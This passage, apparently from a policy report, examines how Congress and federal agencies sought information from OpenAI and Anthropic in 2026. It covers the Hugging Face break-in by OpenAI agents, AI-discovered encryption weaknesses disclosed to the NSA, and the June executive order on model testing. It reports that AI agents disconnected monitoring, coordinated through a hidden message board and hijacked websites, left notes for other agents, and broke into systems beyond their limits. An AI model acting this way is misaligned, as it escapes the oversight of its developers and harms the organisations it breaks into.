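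Twenty-two members signed a similar letter to Anthropic. They also asked why the company's testing partner had failed to notice the incidents (Office of Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). The Democrats also wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify under oath (Becker's Hospital Review, *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*).

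OpenAI had not replied by the end of August 24. That day, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company for information about the hack, according to CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The 29 members of Congress did not have the power to issue a subpoena.

### What the companies handed over

OpenAI answered Casar on August 31, mostly by pointing to public material: a conference talk, a blog post, the METR and Redwood assessments, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar called the reply "insufficient" on September 2 and asked for full answers by September 15. The table compares his requests with what was available by then.

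| What Casar asked for | What OpenAI had provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of the breach | Dates and times in its August report | Little of substance |
| The logs | Six days of supervised access for METR and Redwood | Public release, and some of the models' output |
| Earlier unauthorised internet access | Accounts of several episodes in May and June | A total count |
| Cases in which someone or something disconnected monitoring | Nothing, according to Casar | Confirmation or denial |
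| The models' danger ratings | Nothing, according to Casar | The level, the date and who decided |
| Agencies told about the incident | None named in the reply | Whether it had told any |

Casar complained that OpenAI had declined in its reply to describe the earlier episodes. This was a little unfair, because the technical report OpenAI had published five days before describes several in detail. His complaint about the outside investigation was better founded. METR and Redwood could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the start of the agents' message board in May and what agents did inside OpenAI's own network on July 19. They also warned that they couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

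The blank in the last row is the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI could have named the agencies it had told, or said that it had told none, without revealing trade secrets or helping an attacker.

Casar considered Anthropic's response no better. Office of Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that the company withheld its logs and failed to answer most of the questions fully. Anthropic didn't say how often its models had exceeded their limits in the past year, or whether it had reported any of those events to a government body. It had said it was holding back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into, but that doesn't seem to justify withholding the number of events.

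### The senators and the September hearing

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9, after *The New York Times* reported that the agents had also hijacked public websites to coordinate. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2026) says he wanted records of the agents' operations. He also objected to reports that OpenAI had restricted the outside audit and had made changes to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that left the model harder to audit. He set a deadline of September 24, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

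Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a formal investigation. His letter has the same date as Blumenthal's (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), though it became public on September 10. Hawley wrote as chairman of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that covers disaster management. He asked 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents on the incident and OpenAI's internal policies, all by October 1 (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report.

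Hawley also asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Those records would be much more useful to Congress than another technical account because they might show who decided in June that the test could continue, and when OpenAI first suspected its own agents.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, urged Altman to give federal cyber agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman responded to the senators by pointing to the investigation the company had already carried out and the detailed report it had published.

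Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks on September 30, the day before his deadline. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses including Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing group Apollo Research, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems. Painter was the most important witness on the facts because METR was one of only two groups that OpenAI had let examine the agents' behaviour independently, although he could describe only what OpenAI had let METR see.

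Krishnan's (2026) *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* reports that senators pressed for both at the hearing, and that Hawley argued developers should face product-liability standards. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products. It could also bring out information, but only if someone sues, because a plaintiff can demand documents from the other side. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it wasn't clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

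### From a letter to a court order

Letters from Congress have no legal force, but companies answer them because they want good relations with lawmakers or worry about what lawmakers might do next.

The next step is a subpoena. Both chambers allow their committees and subcommittees to issue them, and each committee's rules determine who must approve one. Many House chairs can issue one alone, while a Senate chair often needs the senior minority member's agreement or a committee vote. As a chairman, Hawley could start that process, but his September letter was only a request.

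If a company refuses a subpoena, the committee can ask the full House or Senate to vote to hold the company or its chief executive in contempt and refer the case to the US attorney in Washington. Refusing to testify or produce documents is a crime, and an individual can go to jail for one month to a year, but in practice the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can instead ask a court to order compliance, and anyone who defies the order risks penalties for contempt of court.

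Enforcing a congressional subpoena in court works, but slowly. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising site it was investigating over sex trafficking. When he refused to comply, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. About three months passed between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 agents breaking into Hugging Face and senators questioning METR about it, so a ten-month dispute could easily outlast the models it was about.

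A court would also ask why Congress wanted the information. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Senate was investigating a former attorney general's conduct, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to compel testimony from his brother, a private citizen. The justices reasoned that Congress can't legislate well without information, and that people who have it don't always volunteer it. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over House subpoenas for President Trump's financial records, the Court restated that a subpoena must serve a valid legislative purpose, and that Congress can't use one to enforce the criminal law or to expose people for the sake of exposure. The Court added stricter tests for subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers, but those tests wouldn't help an AI company.

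OpenAI would have some basis for arguing that Congress was doing a prosecutor's job. Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins could count as a federal crime, and Casar wanted an investigation of the company's "culpability". The argument would probably fail, because courts rarely question a plausible legislative purpose. Casar's letter also called for new federal guardrails, Blumenthal tied his letter to a bill he had introduced with Hawley, and Hawley asked who is liable when AI goes rogue. Congress can legislate on all of these matters.

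The company might do better by claiming legal privilege. OpenAI says it retained the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement so they can treat an investigation's findings as confidential legal work. Committees have traditionally asserted the right to overrule such claims, but the Court in *Mazars* said subpoena recipients have long kept such privileges.

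### Why the minority could only write letters

Casar couldn't take even the first of these steps, because a committee acts through its chair or by majority vote, and the majority party normally controls both. A minority member can propose a subpoena, and occasionally enough majority members vote for it to pass. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat who later signed Casar's letters, won a House subcommittee vote to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein because three Republicans joined the Democrats.

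Casar, who sits on the House Oversight Committee, could also have tried a 1928 law that requires federal agencies to provide information when any seven members of that committee ask for it. Seven Democrats could use it to ask CISA what OpenAI had reported, but not to question OpenAI itself. Courts haven't settled whether members can enforce such a request when an agency refuses.

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and will chair every committee. Ramirez is the senior Democrat on the House cyber subcommittee, and Blumenthal is the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the panel that pursued Backpage. Both are well placed to lead inquiries, but the party has to settle its committee assignments first. Hawley will lose his chair, but the Senate inquiry could continue because he and Blumenthal have worked together on AI.

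The new chairs will still depend on the Justice Department or the courts to enforce a subpoena. President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a company for contempt, so Democrats may prefer to sue. House chairs will also have to issue their own subpoenas, because those from the old Congress lapse when it ends.

### What a subpoena can't do

Even a Democratic Congress would have had no obvious reason to subpoena OpenAI in June 2026, because nobody outside the company was publicly discussing what its agents had done in May. Congress didn't know enough to ask until after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

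Anthropic's incidents would have been even harder for Congress to learn about, because the earliest happened in April and the company didn't recognise them until July 24. If a committee had demanded a list of such incidents in June, Anthropic could have honestly replied that there were none. Even a law requiring prompt reports wouldn't have revealed them sooner if the deadline ran from the day of discovery. Congress would also have had to require developers to monitor their tests.

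The questions in the letters came largely from press reports and the companies' own disclosures. Casar's staff knew to ask about disconnected monitoring, and about notes that an agent had reportedly left for other agents, because Reuters had reported both. Question 13 depends less on earlier reporting because it asks about a whole category of event over a year. A committee could put the same question to every frontier developer without waiting for an incident to become public, and a subpoena would make the question much harder to ignore.

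Even when Congress knows exactly what to request, keeping sensitive material confidential is a problem. Raw logs may contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and private information about the victims, so Casar's demand that the companies release them publicly was probably a mistake. A committee could read them in private. When Hawley demanded documents about chatbots and children from AI companies in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. Such an agreement depends heavily on trust, because the Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in Congress. A company would have little legal remedy if a senator read its secrets aloud at a hearing.

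## The encryption weaknesses of late 2026: private warnings to the NSA

The Hugging Face break-in became public within days because it had a victim. In the same year, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. No victim could report these weaknesses, and the companies told the government about them privately. Most people, probably including most members of Congress, first heard about the findings on December 2, when the NSA issued a warning that didn't say which encryption methods were at risk.

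### Mathematical weaknesses and post-quantum cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a related technique, the digital signature, proves who wrote a message or a piece of software. These methods protect bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks, as Paoletto explained in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Many of them rely on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut to the answer. If it cuts the work from a billion years to a million, nobody is in danger yet, but if it cuts the work to a few days, an attacker can read messages or forge signatures. An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in one product, so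 the maker can correct the code. A mathematical weakness affects every browser, bank, phone and water pump controller that uses the method, even if the software follows the encryption standard perfectly. To fix it, each maker has to switch its products to a different method, and every system they exchange data with has to switch too.

Post-quantum cryptography is the main replacement. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines it as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other method in wide use, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems. They are therefore also useful against some AI discoveries, because a mathematical shortcut for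 breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography wouldn't necessarily work on them.

### From private talks to public statements

VandeHei traced the private talks between the Trump administration and the developers back to the summer. The dates of the reported research pauses come from a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The companies and agencies themselves published most of the other information.

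| Date in 2026 | Event | Findings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google tell the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress | Withheld |
| July 28 | Anthropic publishes attacks on HAWK and a shortened form of AES | Published |
| October and November | Anthropic, then Google, reportedly halt cryptography research at the NSA's request | Cryptography research in general |
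| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its result on post-quantum encryption | Published |
| December 2 | The NSA issues an advisory; the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issue a separate statement | Withheld |
| December 3 | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards | Apparently the published result |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement | Withheld |

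The timing made it easy to confuse the published findings with the withheld ones. On a Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. That Wednesday, the NSA told the operators of its most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum encryption faster because of discoveries it didn't describe. A reader could reasonably have wondered why the government was recommending the kind of encryption Anthropic had just attacked.

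### What Anthropic made public

Anthropic had also published cryptographic research in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. They also found a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected any system in use.

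Outsiders could check the HAWK attack fairly easily. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result, a subtler speed-up, was harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

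Officials who receive such a finding in secret have to check it without most of those outside experts, which probably helps explain why the companies went to the NSA. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis.

The November 30 result concerned lattices, regular grids of points that underlie some post-quantum standards. It suggested theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods, including ML-KEM, the standard that lets two computers agree on a secret key. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) described the mathematics as possibly weaker than expected, but not weak enough to abandon. The NSA hasn't announced any plan to stop using ML-KEM.

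*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed that result to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing it. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this type of mathematics. This is probably as close as a mathematical finding can get to coordinated disclosure. There was no single maker to warn, so Anthropic first told people who could judge the result, then published it for everyone else to examine.

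### What the companies kept back

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account of the withheld findings in a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

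The companies also said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public can't check how quickly they reported, because they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, along with their methods. In the Hugging Face case, a dated account showed that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A committee would need similar dates to tell whether the companies waited a day or three months.

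The findings are almost certainly real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The NSA had briefed the British centre, so this isn't fully independent confirmation, but a technical agency is unlikely to vouch for a discovery it doubts. It is much less clear how serious the findings are. Neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the weaknesses break an encryption method completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind it.

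VandeHei reported that the developers also told officials they hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is a capability result, whereas the specific weaknesses are third-party flaws in shared mathematics. Officials can respond to the flaws by telling people to replace the methods at risk. They can do less about the capability result, which suggests that a model might break another method next year, because they don't know which method that would be. This may be why the NSA took an interest in the research itself as well as its findings so far.

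### Which methods might be affected

No official statement names the methods, so the names in circulation come from individuals whose evidence varies a lot.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed on X that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Prince's advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography is affected. Prince evidently knew more than he could say, but his advice was a precaution, and he didn't say that both methods had failed.

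Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptographic library, inferred from the guidance accompanying the NSA's advisory that the secret discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works without a quantum computer, according to the summary in Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). The guidance is thin evidence for this. The NSA listed several methods for operators to find and remove, but it didn't say that anyone had broken or weakened them, and it hadn't approved any of them for the most sensitive systems. It also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap, which would be odd advice if the agency thought all RSA was broken.

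The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used 256-bit elliptic curve, was "broken". He cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack on it takes less work than the method's designers intended, even if the attack still needs too much computing power to run.

P-256 is therefore the best-supported guess, but the two matching reports may not be independent evidence, because Schneier's source could have relied on the same guidance as Valsorda.

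### The two messages of December 2

In its advisory, the NSA said the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a separate statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. They described this as their current assessment, reached in consultation with the companies.

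The two messages are compatible if read carefully. The agencies denied a threat that was both immediate and widespread. That denial would be consistent with an attack that works now but is very expensive, or with a cheap one that is still two years away. The expensive attack could matter a great deal to a government with valuable secrets, and the cheap one could matter a great deal to everyone.

The audiences also differed. The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and other highly sensitive information. It pointed out that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a foreign spy agency records an encrypted diplomatic cable today and can't read it until 2032. That isn't an immediate threat in the ordinary sense, but it is already a problem if the cable has to stay secret for 25 years.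 Someone logging in to a bank usually cares much less whether a stranger can read that session six years later.

Operators also had an ordinary reason to hurry, because a January 1 deadline was approaching under the NSA's rules for those systems (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The civilian timetable was much slower. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary, an executive order of June 23 put the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director in charge of coordinating the federal switch. Matishak and Martin reported that the order set deadlines of 2030 for keys and 2031 for digital signatures on the most important systems, with agencies due to finish by 2035.

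Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the advisories. According to Soghoian, Joyce saw the matter as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. That seems the most sensible reading, but the agencies could have made it much clearer by explaining in one place who needed to act and how soon.

The next day, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but this didn't clear up the confusion. Soghoian took the statement to be about the published lattice work and criticised NIST for not addressing the private disclosures. But CAISI, which is part of NIST, had been hearing from the developers since the summer, according to VandeHei. NIST therefore probably didn't mention the disclosures more because they were secret than because it didn't know about them.

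The result was several days of alarm. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo and colleagues reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and quoted a US official saying that people didn't need to hoard food. Soghoian worried that fear would make organisations rush the switch, which could take important systems down. VandeHei reported that the NSA had issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which may be why the messages were so inconsistent.

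### The reported request to stop

By December, some of the research had apparently stopped. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported a request, but couldn't tell whether every company had complied. Soghoian went further and wrote that the NSA had already shut the research down. Reuters described only a request, which a company can refuse without breaking the law.

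VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress against encryption. He also claimed, more broadly, that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the agency disputed reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. The disagreement may be partly about wording. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI in general if it had asked only for a halt to code-breaking work, or if companies had volunteered to stop after a worrying conversation. But *The New York Times* had also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI paused at the NSA's request, so the claim doesn't depend on a single outlet, although the outlets could have relied on the same anonymous sources. A request of some kind seems likely. The broader claim about unreleased models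 is harder to assess, because outsiders can't compare the two accounts without a model's name.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and "who sees what when".

The NSA may want something firmer than a pause, and has shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Reuters' sources. The rules would require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and would require companies to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The agency is also considering a requirement that it see any significant code-breaking finding first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal legal requirements, how the government would impose them, or which agency would enforce them.

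A first-look rule would make mandatory what Anthropic and OpenAI say they did voluntarily, but its scope would be narrow. For example, a rule about code-breaking research wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The government often requires security clearances for private employees on sensitive federal projects, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. US developers employ many foreign researchers, who might need exemptions from a clearance requirement or have to leave the work. One of Reuters' sources said officials could even classify research by some non-American cryptographers, who would then lose the right to read their own work.

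Soghoian's main objection is that foreign companies would carry on with the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. If they stop looking, the government will lose these warnings.

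There is still a reasonable case for a pause, because nobody can steal a result that hasn't been produced. The companies thought theft or misuse was enough of a risk to restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their strongest models. But a pause only helps if people use the time to replace vulnerable encryption, and two months is very little when the federal timetable runs to 2035. The companies at least now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

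### Whether any law required the disclosures

No federal law appears to have required Anthropic or OpenAI to tell the NSA what they had found. Laws about cyber incidents are a poor fit, because finding a mathematical shortcut doesn't involve breaking into anything.

The government's statements also suggest that the companies disclosed their findings voluntarily. The NSA wrote that companies had "engaged with the U.S. government to responsibly disclose" their discoveries, which is how people usually describe a voluntary report. When Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised the companies' cooperation on December 5, he cited the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, rather than a statute. The proposed first-look rule is perhaps the best evidence, because the NSA would have little reason to ask for a legal right to see these findings first if it already had one.

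The companies' testing agreements with CAISI or their government contracts might have required them to share certain results, but the public can't tell without seeing the terms. Any such requirement would bind only the company that agreed to it. A developer with no agreement could apparently have found the same weaknesses and kept quiet without breaking a federal reporting law.

The companies could also choose whom to tell. VandeHei said the NSA and CAISI received the early warnings. He didn't mention CISA, even though it co-signed the December 2 statement and supports the power companies, hospitals and water systems that will have to replace their encryption. The NSA was a natural choice because it has the mathematicians, but it also breaks codes, so it might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it.

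### How Congress learns of private talks

Neither company had a general legal duty to tell Congress. The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, instead requires the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of agencies involved in intelligence activities to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of those activities. This includes significant activities that an agency expects to undertake and significant intelligence failures, which it must report in writing. The agencies must also give either committee the material about intelligence activities that it requests for its work. They may take account of the need to protect sensitive sources and methods.

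Suppose OpenAI tells the NSA in August that its model has found a weakness in a common encryption method, and intends to do nothing more. The NSA's director has to decide whether the matter falls under the Act. If it does, the agency informs the two intelligence committees, whose members can question officials in closed sessions. The House Homeland Security Committee oversees CISA, but its members may hear nothing unless they also sit on an intelligence committee.

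The director's decision isn't straightforward, because the Act doesn't fully define an intelligence activity. Using the weakness to read a foreign government's messages would clearly be one. If the NSA only helped a company warn people about a flaw, it could argue that this was cyber defence. Asking a developer to stop its research could count as either. CAISI's talks with the companies are even less likely to count as an intelligence activity, because CAISI is a testing body within the Commerce Department, not an intelligence agency.

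The committees can close some of that gap by asking about a whole category of reports, such as every cryptographic finding that a developer has reported to the NSA since January. But what they receive will often be classified, and members can't simply pass it on to colleagues who write the laws on infrastructure or consumer protection. If a member mentions a conclusion in public, as Senator Warner did with Mythos, those colleagues still can't check it.

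It isn't publicly known whether the NSA told the intelligence committees about the encryption talks during the summer. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI described consulting the government but didn't mention Congress.

The House Homeland Security Committee's cyber subcommittee took a more public route, scheduling an open hearing for December 10 on the risks that frontier AI poses to encryption and on whether the country is ready for a major incident. The committee's *Not If, But When* lists four witnesses: Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos; Stacy O'Mara of the security company Armadin; Tatyana Bolton of the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition; and Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and power lines, so Lee and Bolton were well placed to explain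 how long a utility might need to replace its encryption. The list included nobody from the NSA, CISA, Anthropic or OpenAI who could tell members when the government first learned that encryption might need replacing.

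## The June 2026 executive order and the White House Accord: disclosure by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell the NSA about their encryption findings, and the Trump administration has built most of its AI safety policy on this kind of voluntary cooperation. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can let the government test powerful models before other organisations get them. In the White House Accord of September 29, six companies promised to monitor and audit their own work. Both arrangements depend on consent, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how much companies would tell the government and what officials could do if a company refused.

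### How a model becomes "covered"

The order was a response to Mythos and similar models, and it was milder than its early drafts. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that one unsigned draft would have made government vetting mandatory. According to Aletihad (2026), an Abu Dhabi news outlet, the original draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while companies pushed for 14. Trump signed an order with a 30-day period. OpenAI's Sam Altman said it "gets the balance right".

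The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director has the final say, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director.

Suppose a company is training a model that has started finding zero-days on its own. The company can ask the government whether the model is covered, but this and every later step is voluntary. If the model is covered, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company and the government can then choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early, such as a bank or a power company that wants to look for flaws in its own systems.

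Under the order, the 30 days come before a model is released to other trusted partners, not before public release, as news reports often say. Release to partners may come much earlier. If the order had existed in April, the government would have had access to Mythos before the first 40 or so members of Project Glasswing received it. A review tied to public release would have been useless in that case, because Anthropic wasn't planning to release Mythos publicly.

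This part of the order can't be the basis for any licensing or pre-approval requirement, so it gives officials no way to block a release, even if the tests go badly. To block one, they would need a power from another law, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

The design is also circular. Officials can designate only the models they know about, and they normally learn of an unreleased model from its developer. But the developer may not know whether its model is over the threshold, because the threshold is classified and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

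### A clearinghouse for flaws

The order deals with third-party flaws separately. The Treasury had 30 days, until July 2, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, verify reported flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches.

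A clearinghouse could be quite useful. Without one, if three developers' models all scanned the same open-source component, used in a town's water pumps and thousands of other products, its volunteer maintainers might get three overlapping reports in a week, along with dozens of false alarms. A clearinghouse could check the flaw once, send the maintainers a single report and warn the utilities when a fix was ready. The order separately told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

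No developer has to submit anything. The executive order doesn't define which flaws are serious enough to send, set a deadline for sending them, or specify whether developers should tell the software's maker first. It also can't protect a participating company from an antitrust case or a customer's lawsuit, because a president can't waive the laws behind those claims by executive order.

In October, AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, a programming language that millions of websites use, and some governments and companies shut their sites down while they patched them. The clearinghouse was meant for this sort of emergency. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds described the episode in a November 17 letter to Jay Clayton, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). They complained that the country lacked "a coordinated national strategy" and didn't mention the clearinghouse,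 which suggests that, if it was working by then, it had made little impression on two senators who follow the subject closely.

### What officials had produced by August

The 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete, but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the tests but not the framework. The official explained that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

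Accounts differ on who had read it. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, the day officials briefed the industry, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said those companies and Meta had not yet seen its details. Both reports could be true if the companies had commented on an early draft but hadn't seen how officials used their comments.

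People briefed at the White House that day told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and apparently doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials would take part in each review, with no single agency in charge. They would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

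Excluding open models makes some sense, because officials can test an open model without anyone's permission once it is out, and Chinese developers were never likely to volunteer for an American review. Cantwell and Rounds gave an example of what outsiders can find without a developer's help. Researchers at the AI company Cohere reported that an open Chinese model, Qwen, had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation. But an American company planning to release a powerful open model would apparently fall outside the review too, even though nobody can recall such a model after its release.

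Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pointed to a report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. She took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop using a model while the government examined it. "Employees" could also mean government employees, which fits the order better because the order's requirement to guard against insider risk applies to the government's access.

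Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will get, and it avoids testing versions that will soon be out of date. But developers' most alarming findings in 2026 often came from models that were far from release. The stronger of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that the company never meant to release, so this review might never have covered it.

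By September the companies still seemed unsure how the process worked. Axios reported that officials had not let people at the August meeting photograph or scan the document, so some were relying on memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". Sources didn't know how to engage the government or who would review the models. That suggests officials had formally met the deadline without a procedure companies could follow.

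The same sources said the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models before their release. By the time of the August meeting, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such incidents.

### What CAISI's agreements let the government see

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was already examining models by agreement before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024 with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and that officials said they had renegotiated the Biden-era agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says the agreements allow testing before release, further assessment afterwards and related research.

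In a typical test for cyber abilities, evaluators might give a model a copy of some software with a known weakness and see whether it can find the weakness and write a working exploit. They can repeat the task many times to see how reliably it succeeds. This gives officials their own result, so they don't have to rely on the company, which has reasons to exaggerate its model's abilities as well as to conceal them. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* thought the developers were raising alarms for good reasons, but pointed out that they also have economic incentives "to trumpet their capabilities".

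Testing a model doesn't show officials what happened inside the company that developed it. CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol for weeks without learning that OpenAI's agents had set up a message board on the company's own systems. It also couldn't learn from a test which customers were using a model to attack people.

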